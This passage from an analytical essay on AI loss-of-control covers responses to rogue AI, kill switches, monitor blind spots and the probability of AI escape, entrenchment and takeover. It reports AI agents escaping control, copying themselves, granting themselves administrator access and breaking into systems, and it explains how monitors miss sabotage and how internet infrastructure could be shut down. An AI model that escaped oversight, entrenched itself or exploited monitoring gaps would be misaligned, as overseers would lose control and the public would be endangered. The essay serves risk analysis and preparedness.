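Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the scenario fixed how far the agents had spread and how long attribution took. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so even perfect decisions in the first turn could not have contained the AI before the second. Everyone played an American official, so nobody was trying to outwit the players as a real AI might.

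The players also resembled a real crisis committee less than their roles suggest. Of the 50, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom were in the same run. The conflict between responses to China and responses to an AI is the more reliable finding, because it depends on the choices available and not on how fast the AI spread.

In at least one case, a week was a reasonable guess for how long attribution would take. In July 2026, seven days passed between Hugging Face shutting out its attackers and OpenAI realising that they were its own agents. OpenAI had the agents' records on its own computers, an advantage that a government investigating someone else's AI would lack.

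### What outsiders could notice

Independent investigators might shorten that week if they could spot a rogue AI from public information. *Signals in the Noise* draws on interviews with 14 experts and lists 12 kinds of trace that such an AI could leave. Some are easy to collect. People often post their conversations with AI systems online, for example, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used these posts to document hundreds of incidents. The experts thought the most telling signs were an agent doing far more than its task required, or using skills at a government hacking team's level for a trivial purpose. Activity at inhuman speed is a much weaker sign because it is easy to imitate.

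According to the paper, the most promising place to look is the internet traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on one of these companies has to contact it at every step of its reasoning. Monitoring this traffic could help catch an agent that has taken over other people's computers but whose model still runs on its provider's machines. It would be little use against an AI like Sable, which has its own weights and hardware. The paper rates detecting an AI that copies itself between machines as difficult for outsiders, but much easier for a regulator with access to companies' records.

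Public information alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. For example, OpenAI's agents left their first messages in a software store inside the company, where no outsider could have seen them.

Outsiders might have a better chance of noticing a gradual handover like the one in *AI 2027*. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings can show that an institution is relying more and more on an AI. The paper also warns that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so an institution may give away decisions it never meant to. But these records mostly describe things people chose to do, and there may be no obvious moment to object.

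Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenBrain's committee likewise has plenty of warning signs but no agreed point at which it must act. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

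### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

In the second turn of RAND's exercise, players suggested counterattacks that ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A pulse was also one of three extreme measures that Vermeer assessed, along with an internet shutdown and specialised AI. He chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the rogue AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat and could survive without human maintenance.

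To create the pulse, the United States would set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The pulse would cause voltage spikes in electronic equipment, but nobody knows how much it would destroy. Buildings weaken it, and metal walls without windows reduce its strength about tenfold. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

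15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might take them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse could wreck the power grids and communications people needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered using shielded robots and backups.

An internet shutdown would avoid the nuclear risk but would be hard to complete. One method is to make the companies that run the internet's main networks withdraw the routing information that tells data where to go. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

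Another method is to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail about a day after a shutdown, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Cutting physical connections would be more robust. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, and an AI could find routes through them. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, because its existing copies would keep running and people would have to track them down without the internet.

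Vermeer's third option is to use other AIs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. A hunter would have to be independent enough to beat a clever opponent, but people might then be unable to control it. Restrictions that kept it safe could also make it lose. Its operators could, however, give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for hardware. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative.

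He suggests that governments might combine the three, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order makes sense because the specialised AI would need a network to reach the machines it was meant to clean.

Vermeer's pessimism applies best to an AI that is close to dominance. An entrenched AI that still depended on rented servers and online income would lose both in an internet shutdown, and one that needed people to run its power stations would suffer badly from an electromagnetic pulse. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. He also expects well-planned action by many countries to work better than anything the United States could do alone.

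### The brakes AI companies are building

By September 2026, AI companies were building faster and much less destructive ways to stop their systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI can't be stopped by unplugging one machine, because it runs on many computers at once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described a system in which an AI monitor reads agents' recorded reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

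Thirty minutes would be much faster than the five and a half hours that OpenAI's responders took on 19 July. If the monitor raised the alarm as soon as an AI began copying a file the size of Sable's at one gigabyte a second, the AI would have copied less than a quarter of the file before the pause. But the 30 minutes start only when the monitor detects something, and a small model could have escaped by then.

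Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors detect sabotage. In a test reported with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

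The pattern of misses matters more than the average. If the monitoring had an independent 50% chance of catching any attack each time, the chance of missing a particular attack ten times in a row would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

It missed 20 of the 40 that often, so it evidently has blind spots. An AI that found one could use it repeatedly. Entrenchment takes many separate acts, so the risk of detection normally adds up, but a reliable blind spot would remove much of that risk.

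Other controls cut off resources an agent needs, such as credentials or chips. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, built a product called Agent Kill Switch that can stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and that also blocks the agent's credentials. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. A stolen copy of a model could not run on a chip whose licence the authorities had withdrawn. For this to work, chipmakers would have to protect the chips much better against tampering, and the countries with access to the technology would need to build the same controls into all cutting-edge AI chips.

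### Which aims each response could still defeat

Nobody has tried most of these responses against a real rogue AI, so the table gives judgements based on how each one works.

| Response | Escape | Entrenchment | A bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses its AI | Yes, if the alert comes before the copying finishes | No, once copies are running elsewhere | Only while the AI still depends on the developer's machines |
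| Companies block an agent's credentials | Yes, if the agent needs them to get out | Partly. It loses accounts but keeps any weights it has stolen | Unlikely |
| Authorities withdraw chip licences | Perhaps, by leaving a copy with nowhere to run | Yes, if nearly all suitable chips need a licence | Only if people still control the licences |
| Hunter/killer AI deletes copies | Possibly, though simpler methods may be enough | Possibly | Doubtful |
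| Governments shut down the internet | Out of proportion | It could slow the AI's spread and cut its income, but copies would survive | It might delay an attack |
| The United States sets off electromagnetic pulses | Out of proportion | Possibly, at enormous cost | Unlikely if the AI can recover faster than people |

Escape is the easiest aim to stop, but only for a short time. Once Sable's weights are on machines Sable controls, Galvanic can pause all of its own copies without stopping the escaped one. Entrenchment leaves more time, but stopping it requires many companies and countries to cooperate, preferably before anyone knows which AI they are looking for.

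The mildest response in the table might still have prevented dominance in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 never left OpenBrain's data centres, so the committee could have stopped it with a single vote in October 2027. A rule like OpenAI's would have helped because it requires a pause unless someone justifies continuing, whereas OpenBrain's safety team had to make the case for stopping. The rule would also have needed a switch that Agent-4 couldn't tamper with, but by then OpenBrain had put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

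## Probability estimates: what changes when the three aims are counted as one

A single probability of "AI takeover" is of little use to a government unless the forecaster explains which aim it refers to. Counting escape, entrenchment and dominance as one goal can make the danger look much larger or much smaller than it is. Readers can make either mistake with the best-known estimates, because these cover human extinction or permanent disempowerment and give little information about milder outcomes.

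### A chain with made-up numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misaligned AI has a 30% chance of escaping. If it escapes, it has a 30% chance of entrenching itself, and if it does that, it has a 10% chance of going on to achieve dominance. Its chance of dominance by this route is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009,

or 0.9%.

| How far the AI gets | Probability |
|---|---|
| It never escapes | 70% |
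| It escapes but never entrenches itself | 21% |
| It entrenches itself but never achieves dominance | 8.1% |
| It achieves dominance | 0.9% |

A reader who mistakes a 30% chance that an AI escapes for the chance of a takeover, which is 0.9%, overestimates the danger about 33-fold. Giving only the 0.9% figure would lead readers to underestimate the danger, because they would not learn of the 9% chance that an AI becomes entrenched, whether or not it later achieves dominance.

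How much the second mistake matters depends on how bad entrenchment is. If entrenchment without dominance were a tenth as bad as dominance, the two outcomes would contribute almost equally to expected harm, since 8.1% × 0.1 is 0.81%.

Experts who agree on every probability can also seem to disagree. Asked how likely dominance is, one might give the probability once an AI is entrenched (10%), another the probability once it has escaped (3%), and a third the probability from today (0.9%).

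A single chain leaves out routes that skip a step. In *AI 2027*, the AI never escapes, because people keep giving it more power where it is. If a route like that adds a separate 2% chance of dominance, the total rises to 2.9%, more than three times the chain's estimate. Perfect security against escape would then reduce the chance of dominance from 2.9% to 2%, rather than to zero as it would if the chain were the only route.

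### Adding the time each aim needs

Each step also needs enough time, which is the condition Pr(W ≥ T). The simplest assumption is that a disruption is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted. Its length then follows an exponential distribution. If the average length is m, the chance that it lasts at least as long as the required time t is

Pr(W ≥ t) = e^(−t/m).

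The same formula works for an AI that stays hidden, with m as the average time before someone finds it.

| Time the AI needs | If disruption lasts 5 days on average | If the AI stays hidden for 180 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0.25% | 85% |
| 2 years | practically nil | 1.7% |

Both averages are invented, but they are not far from recorded cases. The best-known cyberattacks caused outages of days or weeks. An average of 180 days means that half of all intruders last at least 125 days, close to the median of 122 days for espionage.

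An AI that needs one day to escape will probably succeed in either column. If an AI needs 30 days to entrench itself, hiding makes it about 340 times as likely to succeed. An AI that needs two years to achieve dominance will probably fail in both columns, so the important question is whether it really needs that long. If people had already automated their industry and the AI needed only three more days, a disruption averaging five days would last long enough 55% of the time.

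Rare long cases matter here, as they do for dwell time. If nine in ten disruptions last 2 days on average and the rest average 32 days, the overall average is still 5 days, but the chance of a disruption lasting 30 days rises to 3.9%, about sixteen times the figure in the table. The chance of one lasting two years is still practically zero, so a few very long disruptions could help an AI entrench itself without helping one that has to build its own factories.

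The two calculations can be combined. The 30% chance of entrenchment after escape might come from a 35% chance that the AI has the necessary skills and an 85% chance that it stays hidden for the 30 days it needs. If people discovered it immediately and it had to do the same work during a five-day disruption, such as a blackout, its overall chance of entrenchment would fall from about 9% to about 0.03%. Two forecasters who agree about the AI's skills could therefore reach either answer, depending on whether they assume it would probably stay hidden or be discovered immediately.

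### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021, contains the best-known estimate built from a chain of steps. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith summarised the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The running totals below come from multiplying each probability by those above it.

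| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Making such AI safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
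| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The fifth premise is the closest to dominance. Carlsmith gave it a 40% probability because he thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was very different from the end of human power. But he also thought that a world that had let things get so bad would be in serious trouble, and he was far from certain that it would start to respond effectively at that point, though it might.

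People usually quote only Carlsmith's final estimate, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. By the same numbers, there is a further 8% chance that power-seeking AIs do more than a trillion dollars of damage but humanity stays in charge. He considered that outcome more likely than existential catastrophe, and it would be worse than any cyberattack so far.

That 8% does not measure entrenchment, because an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage and be deleted the same day, or control thousands of machines for decades without harming anyone. Carlsmith discusses entrenchment briefly and separately, without using the word. He imagines an AI with so many backup copies that people could not destroy them all without something as extreme as shutting down the internet. People might then have to share power with it. He thinks the situation would probably be "quite dire" by then, and doubts that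 sharing power would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reason to seek more power.

He gives no probability for this. If an AI were in that position in 2070, humanity would still count as having kept its power under his chain. The headline figure therefore excludes an entrenched AI, as does the 0.9% in the invented example.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He described the six-premise figure as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

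### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. The gap comes mostly from the fifth premise, rather than from a general disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The cumulative estimates through the fourth premise, which covers a trillion dollars of damage, are close, at 14% and 10%. After the fifth, they differ by a factor of ten. The superforecasters thought AIs would be harder to make safe than Carlsmith did, but they also thought people would nearly always stop the damage from growing into permanent disempowerment.

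The sixth premise widens the gap further, but it has no bearing on dominance, which an AI can achieve whether or not the resulting future is good. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. The takeover estimates to compare are 5.4% and 0.5%.

The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they considered all the premises together. The difference may be partly arithmetic, because the forecaster in the middle on one premise is often not in the middle on the next, so the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. People may also give lower answers when they estimate one step at a time.

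The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and updated their answers. Their arguments barely changed Carlsmith's mind, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, where their record is less proven. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view because people with good judgement kept arriving at lower figures after engaging with the arguments. That seems fair, because skill at predicting elections or wars over the next year is some evidence of skill at predicting AI over fifty years, though much weaker evidence than it is for short-range questions.

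Both sets of estimates predate the agents of 2026, which already do much of what the first premise describes and which companies plainly have incentives to build. Setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged raises the chance of disempowerment to about 10% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.7% on the superforecasters'. So even with faster progress, the forecasters would still disagree about whether people can contain an AI that has started doing serious damage.

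A longer deadline might bring the estimates closer together. In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that people worried about AI and sceptics disagreed less about longer periods. Some of the sceptics may expect dominance to be slow rather than impossible. A low estimate for 2070 could reflect either view, but someone who expects dominance to be slow has much more reason to worry about entrenchment in the meantime.

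### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys reach more people but have to describe the outcome in a sentence. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI research. Its report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives results for three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each person saw only one version.

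| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first. Under the first, future AI advances could end humanity because people lost control of an AI or because somebody used an obedient AI to design a plague. The first probability should therefore be at least as high as the second, but the median answer to the second version was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. However, the previous year's survey had the same two medians, so the difference is probably not due to chance in who saw which question.

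The 100-year limit hardly lowered the respondents' estimates. They may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline. In the second case, the survey would be less useful for judging how long an AI would need.

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, and none covers an AI that people could remove, but with terrible losses. A median of 5% is consistent with almost any view of entrenchment. A researcher who expects AIs to become entrenched everywhere and remain a nuisance forever could answer 5%, and so could one who expects people to delete every rogue AI within a week.

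AI Impacts did ask about one milder development, AI systems that "take actions to attain power". Researchers judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and this was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance. OpenAI's agents arguably took such actions already in 2026, when they created administrator accounts for themselves, but they were trying to pass a test, and the researchers may have had something more ambitious in mind.

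AI Impacts cautions that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and only 15% of those it contacted took part. It also cites a related study in which wording had a far larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

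*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a modified version of the first question and reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer of about 50% before it began. That is about ten times the 2023 figure, but the two are not directly comparable. People who attend a talk about AI risk are not typical AI researchers, AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, and respondents chose from ranges instead of writing their own number. The researchers also added a remark containing the word "unimpeded", which could have led people to disregard efforts to stop the AI.

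### Why listing the ways raises the estimate

Psychologists have an explanation for why a narrower question can get a higher answer. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. In their theory, a person weighs the support for a hypothesis H against the support for its alternative A:

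judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Here s is how strong the evidence seems to the person considering it. Breaking a hypothesis into its parts usually brings more evidence to mind. For example, people judge a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more probable than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that takeover has a support of 2 and continued human control has a support of 8, so the judged probability of takeover is 20%. A questionnaire can change this estimate without giving respondents any new information. If it lists stolen weights, hijacked servers, bribed officials and engineered viruses, the support for takeover might rise to 3, and the estimate rises to 27%. If it instead lists the ways that companies, banks, police forces and armies could stop an AI, the support for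 human control might rise to 12, and the estimate falls to 14%.

"Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may have worked the same way by giving researchers a definite mechanism to imagine, but this is a guess, since AI Impacts did not test it. The theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite should add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

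Tversky and Koehler found that listing the parts of an event changed people's estimates less when they judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. A forecaster might therefore do better to ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures an AI becomes entrenched than to ask how probable entrenchment is.

Naming escape, entrenchment and dominance separately might lead people to overestimate the risk if they added the three probabilities together. In the first example, the sum would be 30% + 9% + 0.9%, or about 40%. But an AI that achieves dominance by that route has already escaped and entrenched itself, so the chance that it achieves at least one of the three is still 30%.

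### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite complaint is that dividing an event into steps makes it look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Six steps with even odds multiply to about 2%, so anyone who picks six steps and gives each a moderate probability will get a very low answer.

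Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who says the first and most important error is forgetting that the probability of each later stage must assume success at every earlier one. For example, someone estimating Trump's chances at the party convention should have imagined a Trump who had already won months of primaries, not the outsider of the previous summer.

The same error is easy to make about an escaped AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that future AI is equally likely to be weak or strong.

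| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of entrenchment after escape | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of dominance after entrenchment | 1% | 19% | 10% |

Averaged across the two AIs, the chances of the three steps are 30%, 30% and 10%, as in the original chain, and they multiply to 0.9%. The weak AI's chance of dominance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the strong AI's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.19, or 4.75%. The true chance is the average of these two figures, about 2.4%, which is more than twice 0.9%. An AI that has escaped is probably a strong one, so its chance of entrenching itself is 43%, not 30%, and its chance of dominance after that is 18%, not 10%.

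Yudkowsky also worries that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. The reference entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* notes that prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That would fit an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without the market, 90% might have sounded overconfident, particularly to readers who had studied overconfidence.

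Defenders of the method reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and that the errors come from bad inputs. One surprising nomination is weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes need many things to go right, and that a forecaster who uses only two or three premises may be hiding those requirements. He tried a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately made the two versions agree.

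Other critics of Carlsmith's report think that a series of steps must succeed for humanity to survive, rather than for an AI to take over. If humanity needs five independent safeguards to work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%. Whether these critics are right depends on the AI's aim. Preventing every escape requires every developer to succeed, but an AI seeking dominance has to get past most of humanity's defences itself.

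*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to disaster can also exaggerate the total probability. Suppose there are ten independent routes to dominance, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The total is about 5%. A forecaster who assigns each route 2%, because that feels suitably small, will get about 18%. Adding a route that skips escape is still right if the route is real, but its probability needs as much scrutiny as that of the chain that includes escape.

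### Estimates from 2026

Recent public statements are more alarming than the older surveys, but they rarely separate the outcomes. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports two such statements from September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

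Hubinger's number covers extinction, which is narrower than dominance. Amodei's statement describes something an AI might become able to do, but gives no probability that it will. An AI that controlled the internet would be deeply entrenched, but it would still need people to run the power stations. The two statements therefore can't be combined into a prediction that AI might take over the world next year. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which neither statement covers.

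METR came closer to separating the aims in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report looked at the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside their developer's control. This risk concerns escape and entrenchment, and it could be worrying even if the chance of dominance were close to zero.

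### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR responded two months later in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

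The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The verdict concerns catastrophic harm, so it applies most directly to dominance. It covers entrenchment only where an entrenched AI would go on to cause a catastrophe, and it hardly covers escape. Claude models had already broken into three organisations' real systems during tests that year, which is consistent with a low estimated probability of catastrophe. Anthropic usefully argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, but both arguments are about catastrophic harm. An AI that copied itself to a rented server and quietly paid for it might not count under either.

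Limited capability also justifies more confidence about some aims than others. Dominance requires the most capability, so a model can fall far short of it and still be good at copying files. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually succeeded in Palisade's replication tests. Anyone who took METR's verdict as an estimate of escape would therefore be relying on models to lack the capabilities they are closest to having.

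*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's report considers misalignment separately from the dangers of automated research and of chemical or biological weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from automated research by the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

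If weak capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, the estimate can go out of date as soon as a stronger model arrives. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower humanity. She wants outside investigators to publish the evidence behind their judgements so that others can check them. For each aim, that evidence would need to include how long an AI could stay hidden and how much it could do in that time.
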